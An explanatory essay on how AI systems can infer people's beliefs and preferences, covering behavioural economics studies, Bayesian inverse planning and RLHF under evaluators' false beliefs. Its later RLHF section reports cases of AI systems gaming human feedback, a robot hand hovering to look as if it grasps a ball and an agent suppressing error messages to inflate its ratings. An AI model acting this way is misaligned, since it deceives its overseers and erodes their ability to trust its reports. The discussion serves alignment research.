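*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The average member on this contract gave up savings of $600 over their whole membership.

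A $70 fee saves money only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. The simplest explanation is that people signed up expecting to go that often and then didn't. But some members may have liked the flat fee because it makes each extra visit free, which encourages them to go. In that case, they knew their will was weak and found a sensible way to deal with it, and an AI that moved them to the ten-visit pass would be doing them a disservice.

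Another finding fits this second explanation less well. DellaVigna and Malmendier report that members on a monthly contract, who paid extra for the freedom to cancel, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year at the start. Overestimating both one's attendance and one's readiness to cancel would explain all of this. But DellaVigna and Malmendier infer these false beliefs from members' choices. Nobody told a random half of new members how often people like them attend, to test whether that changed who bought the pass.

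Jensen's interviews also bear on self-belief, because he asked the boys what other men earned as well as what they expected to earn themselves. A boy might think that school raises earnings in general but not his own, perhaps because of his race or the quality of his school. Few seemed to think so. The boys expected school to raise their own earnings by slightly more (329 pesos) than they thought it raised those of current workers (287 pesos). So these boys were wrong about the labour market, and Jensen could correct them with information about other people's earnings. When he did, their expectations for themselves rose by almost as much as their estimates for others.

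### When the facts make no difference

Information can fail to change people's choices because they don't take it in, or because they take it in but have other reasons for what they do. Only the second kind of failure counts against the claim that beliefs drive choices.

Survival estimates are an example of the first kind. Heimer and colleagues gave half of their respondents the official survival rates for someone of about their age and sex, but this half's estimates of their own chances hardly differed from the other half's. Perhaps they thought they were exceptions to the average. The Dominican boys only partly believed what they heard. Months after being told that secondary school was worth about 1,300 pesos a month, they expected 765. An assistant that tells someone a probability can't assume that they believe it. In the supplement example, A might hear the true figure of 0.1 and settle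 on 0.3. The supplement would then seem worth $30 a month to A, who would stop buying it at $40 but not at $25.

The poorer boys in Jensen's study are the clearest case of the second kind. He split the sample at the middle of the income range. The information raised the expected reward by about the same amount in both halves, by 344 pesos among the poorer boys and 386 among the better-off. It raised completed schooling by 0.33 years among the better-off boys, but by only 0.04 years among the poorer boys, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most likely the poorer families couldn't pay for more schooling or do without the boys' wages, whatever the boys believed about their earnings in their thirties.

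Jensen acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. He hadn't designed the experiment around income, and the poorer boys started with lower expectations (231 pesos against 417), so after an equal rise, more of them may still have thought school wasn't worth it. Even so, an AI would probably be wrong to conclude that a poor boy left school early out of ignorance, and telling him about wages would not help him.

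In other cases it is harder to say what went wrong. Dupas notes that a fairly large body of American research has found that information alone is often ineffective, with negative results for food choices and mixed results for smoking. Many Americans already know that cigarettes are dangerous, so those who smoke may do so out of habit and enjoyment. Jensen cites a 1990 study by Viscusi, which found that people overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking and smoked less because of it. Accurate information might therefore lead some of them to smoke more.

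Information changes behaviour more when it is new, specific and easy to act on. Dupas describes studies in which Indian households became more likely to purify their water after learning that it was contaminated, and Bangladeshi households more likely to switch wells after learning that theirs contained arsenic. How much people already know also seems to matter. In Cameroon, none of the programmes affected girls in towns, who already had more access to information and far fewer pregnancies.

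### Shared mistakes and personal ones

All the successful experiments gave everyone in a group the same message. Their success supports the claim that beliefs matter, but it is weaker evidence that an AI must represent each person's beliefs, since a designer can correct a shared mistake once for everybody.

Mistaken beliefs about health can be shared or vary from person to person. About seven in ten of the Kenyan girls did not know that older men were riskier, so one talk could serve the whole class, and it probably changed some of their choices. The women in Delavande's study were right on average but wrong in different directions, so a single message would have been useless to them. An assistant would gain most from knowing what the individual believes in cases like this. The evidence for these cases is thinner, however, because nobody corrected each woman's beliefs and then observed what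 she did.

The evidence that beliefs cause changes in choices is stronger for money, but the effect is modest. Among the uninformed Dominican boys, expected rewards accounted for only 1% to 2% of the differences in how far they went at school. This probably understates the role of belief, since the questions were crude and about one boy in ten couldn't answer them. Yet Jensen calculated that closing the whole gap between perceived and measured rewards would raise the share who finish secondary school by about nine percentage points, in a country where 70% don't finish. Beliefs about survival may matter more over a lifetime of saving, but the only evidence so far is a simulation and a correlation.

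Beliefs about oneself are the least tested of the three. Each gym member has a forecast of how often she will go, and the errors seem to be expensive, judging by the $600. Her attendance record would correct her forecast, and an assistant might well have it. The assistant could then predict her visits without asking what she expected, but it would still need to find out whether she chose the flat fee by mistake or to make herself go.

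## How can a machine infer beliefs and preferences together?

Jensen and Delavande could ask people what they believed, but an AI that only watches someone must infer both her beliefs and her preferences from the same behaviour. People do this with one another all the time, and cognitive scientists have built programs that imitate them. Many of these programs use a method called *Bayesian inverse planning*, which AI alignment researchers later borrowed.

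### A student looks for lunch

A hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats Korean food. People who watch this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although that truck never appears.

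*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a program that reaches the same conclusion. It starts with a large set of possible students, who differ in how much they like each of the three trucks and in what they believe about the hidden spot. For each possible student, the program predicts what he would do, including what he would see on the way and how that would change his mind. Every step carries a small penalty, so nobody makes a detour without a reason. The program then compares these predictions with the real path and gives more weight to the possible students who were more likely to take it. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the near truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best wouldn't have turned back.

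Planning goes from wants and beliefs to actions, and this method runs it backwards. The arithmetic is easier to follow with the walker and her umbrella. Suppose an observer considers only four possible walkers. Two of them mind getting wet (with the original utilities of 5, 0 and 10), and two don't mind much (4, 2 and 8). In each pair, one thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.3. Real people don't always pick their best option, so the observer uses a *softmax* rule:

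P(a) ∝ e^(α × EU(a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of an act *a* rises with its expected utility, and α controls how steeply. At α = 0 the walker chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always does what she thinks is best. Here α is 1. The observer starts by treating the four possible walkers as equally likely, then sees the real walker leave her umbrella at home.

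| Possible walker | Chance she gives rain | Probability that she leaves the umbrella | Probability that she is the real walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds getting wet | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Minds getting wet | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Doesn't mind much | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Doesn't mind much | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Each figure in the last column is the figure to its left divided by the total of that left-hand column. The observer now thinks she probably expects a dry day (0.67) but can't say much about whether she minds getting wet (0.43 that she does). If the observer then learns that she heard a forecast of 0.6 and believed it, only two of the four walkers remain possible, and the probability that she minds getting wet drops to 0.31. Learning about her beliefs has changed the observer's estimate of her preferences, even though she has done nothing new.

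Baker and colleagues compared their program with 16 people, who watched animations of students and rated how much each student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. Over 54 scenarios, the program's answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the average human rating of desires and 0.76 with the average rating of beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version that assumed every student knew where all the trucks were had, as expected, a correlation of only 0.11 for beliefs, but its correlation for desires also fell, to 0.67. Modelling beliefs therefore helps even an observer who only wants to infer preferences.

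*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a fuller analysis, gave similar figures with one exception. A crude rule based only on which way the student moved predicted people's judgements of his beliefs about as well as the full program did (0.77 against 0.78), though it did much worse on his desires (0.62 against 0.91). In a second experiment, people knew the student's tastes and had to work out from his path where three unseen food carts stood. The crude rule scored 0.61 on this task and the full program 0.91. Simple cues may therefore be enough in one familiar setting but fail in another.

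All these numbers measure agreement with human observers. The student is a cartoon character, so he has no actual beliefs to compare the program's inferences with. If people share a bias in how they interpret each other, a program with the same bias will score well.

### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues wanted to learn what people value from choices that false beliefs and temptation had distorted. They describe a possible person by five things:

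θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is her *prior belief*, the probabilities she assigns to the possible states of the world before she sets out. U is her utility function, and α is the noise setting from the softmax rule. The other two concern delay. Her discount rate *k* sets how much waiting reduces a reward's value to her. If the delay is *d*, she multiplies the value by 1/(1 + kd). Suppose *k* is 1 and *d* counts days. She will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. On day 30, she will change her mind and take the $100.

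Y is her type of planning. She may not discount at all. If she does, she may be *naive* and fail to foresee that she will change her mind, or *sophisticated* and plan around the change.

The program then applies the same rule as the observer of the umbrella:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each possible person after seeing what she did. P(θ) is the probability before seeing her actions, and Evans and colleagues made every value within fixed limits equally likely. P(actions | θ) comes from applying the softmax rule at each step of her walk.

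The walks take place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that keeps her away from the donuts.

Beth's detour looks like self-control only if she knows which places are open. Suppose the noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The program assigns a probability to every combination of belief and taste. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her path is best explained by a strong liking for noodles, since otherwise she would have had no reason to head there. If she thought it was closed, liking noodles would make no difference to her route.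 So whether the walk is evidence that she likes noodles depends on what she believed.

In this paper's most often quoted result, someone eats donuts in two episodes out of three and reaches the café once, by Beth's long route. Counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because a sophisticated person who likes the café best has good reason to take the detour and may still end up with donuts on other days. A program that ignored temptation would infer a preference for donuts and have to treat the detour as a random error. The noodle shop better illustrates why beliefs matter, because 0.59 is only a mild lean and comes from modelling temptation rather than false belief.

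Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people interpret such walks in the same way. In one, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen her favour the café. They found it most plausible that she had given in to temptation on Alice's route and avoided it on Beth's. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation, and the program's three highest-scoring explanations matched the people's for both routes. So people interpret a walk differently depending on what they think the walker knew.

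In the remaining experiment, 27 of the 50 people who saw the three episodes (54%) said that she preferred the café, a split that chance could easily produce. This is close to the program's 0.59, but when the judges are so evenly divided, we can't use their answers to determine whether the program is right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work.

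### Doing what the person meant

An AI that can infer a mistaken belief could also act on that inference. Someone flying a drone with an unfamiliar controller may know where she wants it to go but still press the wrong button. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a system for such cases, which models what a user believes about the *dynamics*, the rules by which her actions change the world.

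The system first observes people attempting tasks with known goals, and searches for a version of the dynamics under which their actions would have made sense. Later, when a user whose goal is unknown presses a button, the system uses that version to infer what she expected to happen next. It then takes whichever action will come closest to producing that result in reality, which doesn't require knowing her final goal.

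Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Without help, they often crashed, and their play was best explained by assuming they thought the game ran more slowly than it did, as if gravity were weaker. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which let them steady the craft.

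On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that the lander did what they *intended* rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their *actions* rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be chance. Players evidently felt more in control when the system replaced some of their button presses. They were still not good pilots, since their agreement that they had avoided crashing rose only from 1.17 to 3.00.

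This is the best evidence here that inferring a belief can help real people, but the system may have modelled a limit on people's speed as a belief. A player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, and the assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might help anybody. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may plan with a simplified picture of the world even when they know better.

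The other reason concerns whether an AI must model individuals. The system that helped each player had learned from earlier players' pooled attempts, and the researchers got the same result when they later trained it only on that player's own attempts. These players all made the same mistake, so a designer could have corrected it once for everyone, as with the Kenyan girls' mistake about older men.

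The method first infers a user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to infer what the user wants, rather than inferring both together. Reddy and colleagues used several known tasks because data from only one would fit a user who believed that every button led straight to the target. In a simulation, they also tested a program that learned goals and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which fits theoretical results on how hard it is to separate goals from beliefs using behaviour alone. A health assistant that copied the two-stage approach would need some behaviour whose purpose is clear, such as a parent trying to bring down a child's fever.

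### Concepts a person didn't use

Someone standing in a bike lane probably doesn't want a bicycle to hit her, but she may not have noticed the lane. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI has to work out which concepts a person was using before it can tell what she values. They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. Leaving something out of a construal is a little different from having a false belief about it. A person can say how likely she thinks rain is, but a woman who has never thought about bike lanes has no probability to report, and asking her for one would draw her attention to the lane.

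The mathematics is nearly the same, however. In place of P(R | path), the probability of a reward function given the path someone took, the learner computes P(R, T̃ | path), where T̃ is the version of the world that she planned with. Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an AI could do if it ignored T̃:

Loss ≤ D × R_max × γ / (1 − γ)²

D measures the largest gap between the true probabilities and the ones she planned with, R_max is the largest reward, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal when someone plans far ahead, as she might for retirement.

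Rane and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simple mazes made of blue blocks, some of which had a lighter notch that a person could walk through. They simulated a walker who preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but treated every block as solid. In two of the three mazes, she could reach the pink goal only through a notch, so she went to the yellow one. A learner that modelled only rewards inferred, confidently but wrongly, that she preferred yellow, while one that also modelled her construal of the maze inferred that she preferred pink.

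Then 100 people watched the same paths. In this hard case only 70% of them correctly said that she preferred pink, although the instructions had given them a strong hint by warning that some walkers might overlook the notches. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with those of the learner that considered only rewards. Each correlation rests on just four scenarios, so the 70% is more informative.

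Rane and colleagues suggest two cases outside mazes where this matters. A family that doesn't apply for financial support may never have heard of it, and a shopper who buys the expensive brand may not know about the cheaper one. In both cases, an AI that considered only rewards would infer a preference the person doesn't have. The researchers didn't test such cases in their experiments, and they accept that a hand-written list of construals would be "clearly insufficient" in real settings.

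### What the small worlds leave out

In all of this work, a researcher decided in advance what the person might want, believe or overlook. That is feasible with three food trucks. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum allowed seven levels of liking for each truck, which makes 343 combinations. With ten trucks there would be more than 282 million, not counting beliefs, and the program has to work out a plan for each one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this rapid growth, the "curse of dimensionality", as a basic obstacle for both economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from behaviour.

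Methods that don't try to infer beliefs have been used at a much larger scale. The largest known published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning, according to the survey, is in Google Maps. It learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed would add a little error to those estimates, but an occasional mistake may hardly matter over so many trips. An assistant advising that one driver can't rely on other people's trips to outweigh her mistake.

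The people in these small worlds are also simpler than real ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues and others assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. The student learns where the trucks are but never gets better at planning, whereas someone new to managing her savings may improve within months. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds that standard tests leave out other people. A woman who walks past the Korean truck may want Mexican food, or she may be on her way to meet a friend.

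Even recent methods often do not infer beliefs and preferences jointly. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the separate rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then uses those estimates to infer their rewards. It leaves joint inference for future work.

### Letting a language model fill in the world

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to do the part that researchers used to do by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIRAS. A language model translates a description of a scene into formal rules, such as which actions are possible and what blocks the view. It also lists what the person in the scene might want and believe, and reads the picture square by square. A separate program then does the inverse planning.

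They tested LIRAS on the old food truck scenarios, among others, and again measured agreement with human judges.

| System | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| LIRAS, using the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The same, but with the language model also guessing the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 |

LIRAS did about as well on beliefs as the program that Baker and colleagues had written by hand, and somewhat worse on desires. The most useful result is in the second row, where nearly all the agreement disappeared with the same formal description but no inverse planning, so the agreement depended on the planning step. The comparison with o3 is out of date because language models have improved greatly since early 2025, and even then o3 was slightly ahead on some of the other tasks. LIRAS also works only on grids,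 and its description has to include even obvious rules, such as that people can't walk through buildings.

Language models can also supply the probabilities. In the umbrella example, the softmax rule gave the probability that each possible walker would leave the umbrella behind. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian method but uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is for someone with a given goal and belief. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) also uses a language model to compare predicted actions with observed ones. In its setting, a person and a robot see the same construction from different sides. The model predicts the person's next moves for each thing she might be trying to build, and a second step checks those predictions against what she has done.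 The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan and to decide what to say.

This avoids the need to write equations for every situation, but the estimates reflect what a language model has learned about people in general. Such a system may infer that someone who keeps her savings in cash simply likes having cash to hand, when in fact she believes her bank will fail.

### Beliefs in conversation

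What people say is evidence too. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, connected statements about what someone thinks to the beliefs, goals and plans that would explain her actions. An assistant can use the same connection to infer a speaker's beliefs from her statements. If the walker says "it never rains in June", the assistant can give more weight to hypotheses in which the walker expects a dry day.

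Some newer systems track a person's beliefs over time. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) treats each belief as a yes-or-no statement with a probability, and updates the probabilities as the person sees and does more. In realistic settings, the system has no record of the person's true beliefs to learn from, so it looks for beliefs that would make the person's actions plausible. *UserHarness* (2026) has a language model explicitly reconstruct what a user has observed, believes and intends, including what the user believes about other people's beliefs.

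*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) generated scripted dialogues in which the speakers change their minds at planned moments, so a tester can ask what someone believed before the fifth turn and know the right answer. The food truck experiments had no known right answers to check against. But the speakers in the dialogues are invented, and success with them doesn't guarantee success with a real patient who is unsure what she thinks.

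An assistant can also ask questions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that infers a cook's goal from what she says and does. If she says she wants a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, the robot judges pasta more likely. It asks a question only when the answer should be informative enough to justify interrupting her. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is closer to Rane and colleagues' concern with what people overlook. Its robot estimates which features of a task someone ignored in her first demonstrations, asks her to demonstrate the task again with those features in mind, and relies more on the new demonstrations when learning about them.

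Neither robot asks what the person believes, but the same reasoning would apply if one did. An honest answer to one question about the weather would rule out two of the four possible walkers, but it would not settle whether she minds getting wet.

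## What happens when human feedback rests on a false belief?

An AI can also learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, as chatbots do in RLHF, but people can be wrong about that behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They had people choose between pairs of short video clips of its attempts instead of writing a reward function. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, where it only seemed to be holding the ball.

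The evaluators wanted the hand to hold the ball, and they chose clips in which they thought it did. Their preferences were sound, but they held a false belief about what the AI had done, like the rater who thought the assistant had forgotten the umbrella.

The same method worked well when the evaluator could see what was happening. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. For the hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Nobody had to model the evaluators' beliefs, because the engineers knew the truth and could make it visible. Making it visible is harder when the AI's work is long or technical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite later experiments in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to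 check their answers and code.

### Training for what looks good

Suppose an evaluator values a real grasp at 10 and an empty hand at 0. When the hand blocks her view of the ball, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the hand is holding it, so she values the clip at 9. Half of all genuine attempts to grasp the ball end with it on the floor in plain view.

| What the hand does | Average value as the evaluator sees it | Real average value |
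|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the ball | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 | 5 |
| Hovers in front of the ball | 9 | 0 |

Training on her choices therefore favours hovering. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, because they would only measure more precisely how the clips look to her. A similar incentive may teach a chatbot to agree with its raters.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general case. They assume that an evaluator sees some observation *o*, forms a belief about the events *s* that produced it, and judges by the expected value:

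Apparent value(o) = Σₛ B(s given o) × G(s)

When a human evaluator sees only part of what happened, her feedback reflects its apparent value. This is the average of what each possible course of events is really worth to her, weighted by how probable she thinks it is. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats apparent value as real value. With unlimited data, it would train the AI to maximise apparent value.

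Lang and colleagues give examples in which an AI installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. In one, an installation may fail, and the AI can suppress the error message. The evaluator then can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If she is too trusting, the AI learns in training to suppress error messages. They call this *deceptive inflation*: the AI scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its performance more.

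Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the evaluator suspects that silence means the AI did nothing. The AI can prove that it did the work by printing a long log, which she would rather not read. If she is suspicious enough, the AI learns in training to print the log every time. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

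Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't the best, that behaviour must show at least one of the two faults when compared with the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

Lang and colleagues then used a simulated evaluator to test what happens when the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs and builds them into the training. Across four versions of the software examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for her beliefs found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the example where it failed, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI has suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. Even a learner with a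 perfect model of her beliefs can't rule out that she likes having errors suppressed.

When no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is encouraging, since no designer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. But the formula requires a probability for every possible course of events, and nobody has a complete list of these in mind.

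### Crediting a rating to what the evaluator thought she saw

Lang and Forré use a more realistic picture of belief. In their theory, an evaluator thinks in terms of a few *features*, such as whether a piece of computer code is simple or contains a security flaw. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the complete record of what the AI did and what followed. Each feature *i* has a true strength λᵢ(ξ) in that trajectory and a believed strength εᵢ(o), which is how much of the feature the evaluator thinks is there after seeing observation *o*. Rᵢ is how much she values the feature. Real value and feedback then have the same form:

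Real value(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ) × Rᵢ

Feedback(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ

The idea is to credit the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator thought she saw. If she praised the robot hand because she thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only hovering, the learner should conclude that she values grasping and should not reward hovering.

Suppose a woman evaluates an AI health assistant by reading reports on the treatments it recommended. She cares about two features, symptom relief and long-term health. She believes that the treatment in report 1 relieved the symptoms and had no effect on long-term health, so its believed features are (1, 0), and she rates it 2. She believes that the treatment in report 2 did both kinds of good, (1, 1), and rates it 5. Her values follow from two short equations:

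1 × R₁ + 0 × R₂ = 2, so R₁ = 2

1 × R₁ + 1 × R₂ = 5, so R₂ = 3

Suppose the treatment in report 1 damaged the patient's long-term health, so its true features were (1, −1). Its real value to her was 1 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −1. She rated it 2, but by her own values it did more harm than good.

A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs would try to fit the same ratings using the true features. If the rater was right about report 2, the learner would have to solve R₁ − R₂ = 2 and R₁ + R₂ = 5.

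| | Learner that ignores her beliefs | Learner that uses her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of symptom relief | 3.5 | 2 |
| Value of long-term health | 1.5 | 3 |
| Value of the treatment in report 1 | 2 | −1 |

The learner that does not model her beliefs misestimates both of her values and infers that she cares more about relief than about health. An assistant trained on those estimates would keep recommending the harmful treatment and might search for similar ones.

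The correction depends on knowing that she missed the harm. If she had noticed it and still rated the treatment 2, then 3.5 and 1.5 would be her real values. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the learner needs another source of information about her beliefs. It also needs the true features. If the developers already know that the treatment is harmful, they could tell her before she rates it. The method is most useful when an AI can detect the harm but nobody can reliably convey it to the evaluator.

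The learner estimates how she would have rated the treatment if she had known what it did. This estimate is close to an informed preference, but it is narrower than the preferences of a fully informed person because it corrects only her beliefs about the AI's work and leaves her values as they are.

### When the ratings are enough

Without report 2, the learner knows that R₁ is 2 but knows nothing about R₂. The real value of the treatment in report 1 is 2 − R₂, so it could be any number. More ratings of reports like report 1 wouldn't help.

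Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no doubt about the real value of any trajectory. Their completeness theorem gives a test for this. It is enough that the true features of every possible trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the evaluator believes she has seen. If nothing is known about her values beforehand, this condition is necessary as well. The two reports pass:

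(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

The same combination of her ratings gives the real value directly, since 2 × 2 − 1 × 5 = −1. With report 1 alone, the learner can form only multiples of (1, 0), none of which equals (1, −1).

Prior knowledge about a person's values can make up for missing feedback. If the learner already knew that the evaluator cares one and a half times as much about long-term health as about relief, it could infer from report 1 alone that her values are 2 and 3. Lang and Forré give a similar example about a child's taste in stories. Four ratings determine how much the child likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons. Three are enough if the learner knows that a liking for scariness always goes with an equal dislike of moral lessons.

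In another of their examples, an evaluator misses a security flaw in one piece of code and never notices one in any other. Her feedback is then compatible with any attitude to security flaws, including liking them. If she also rates a piece of code in which she does spot a flaw, the ambiguity is removed, even though she is still wrong about the first piece. So an evaluator doesn't need to understand everything she rates, but she does need to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. If a patient has never recognised a treatment's long-term harm in any report, no model of her beliefs can be used to work out from her ratings how much she minds it.

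### Using a language model's concepts in place of hers

The theorem assumes that the learner has a list of the features the evaluator uses and of how strongly she believes each one is present. Nobody has such a list for a real person, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model would work just as well. In their terms, one model *covers* another if, whatever the evaluator's values are, it can reproduce both her feedback and the real value of every trajectory.

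Suppose the evaluator thinks only of "symptom relief", while the learner has separate features for pain and nausea. The learner can reproduce all her judgements by valuing relief from each at 2 and long-term health at 3, so its model covers hers. But the extra detail can create new ambiguity. If both of her reports were about pain, they don't show how much she values relief from nausea. The learner also needs a report about nausea, or a reason to assume she values the two equally. If a covering model is complete, though, it gives the right value for every trajectory, and the learner doesn't need to find out which concepts she uses.

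Lang and Forré suggest that a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots, could supply the features. When such a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers inside the network, its internal representations. Research on these representations suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of the numbers. The proposal has three steps:

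1. Give the evaluator's observations to a version of the model that shares her blind spots, and find the weights on its internal numbers that best predict her ratings.
2. Give the full record of what happened to the unrestricted model, and apply the same weights to its internal numbers.
3. Use the resulting scores, in place of her ratings, to train the AI.

If it worked, the model would detect the harm in report 1 and lower the treatment's rating by as much as she would have.

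The difficult part is building a version of the model with the evaluator's blind spots. If she didn't see some of the evidence, it may be enough to hide the same evidence from the model. If she saw it but didn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They acknowledge that these suggestions are speculative. A model can imitate a person's mistaken answer while its internal representations still encode the truth, in which case the weights would be wrong.

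Prompting for a *typical* evaluator also limits how much the method could help an individual. It might capture mistakes that most people make, like the one about the robot hand. But a patient who misreads her own reports because she thinks diabetes is harmless until it hurts would need a version that models her particular false belief.

The paper contains proofs and small constructed examples but no experiments, and Lang and Forré describe the foundation-model proposal as preliminary. The proofs assume that people add up the values of features, whereas many people in the interviews that Keswani and colleagues discuss used thresholds. The proofs also assume numerical ratings. RLHF usually collects choices between two options, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to such choices with the internal representations of real models. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose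 beliefs the researchers know.

A more direct approach would be to train the AI to tell the evaluator what it knows, so that her belief is correct before she rates anything. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee this. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers measure temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine. Training may produce an AI that reports its own best guess, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both give equally good answers except when the developers are mistaken.

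This holds even if every piece of feedback during training was correct. The theorem rules out only certainty, so it doesn't show that honest systems are unlikely, and it doesn't apply to methods that examine a system's internals as well as its answers. It does show that modelling evaluators' beliefs can be dangerous. An AI that predicts what people will judge true has learned something about their beliefs, and it uses this to satisfy them rather than inform them.

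### Clips that stop before the outcome

An evaluator may see everything in a clip and still have to guess what happens next. Someone who compares the first week of two diets sees the weight loss but not whether it lasts. If she thinks it will last, she may prefer the crash diet, even though her goal is to be healthy in ten years. An evaluator's forecast may also depend on how capable she thinks the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

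*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where every step carries a small penalty. One clip shows the robot going left, for a penalty of 1, and the other shows it going a different way, for a penalty of 2. A common method of learning from such choices adds up only the rewards inside each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the clip with the smaller penalty. But someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will choose the other clip. Someone who thinks a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, will choose the clip where it goes left.

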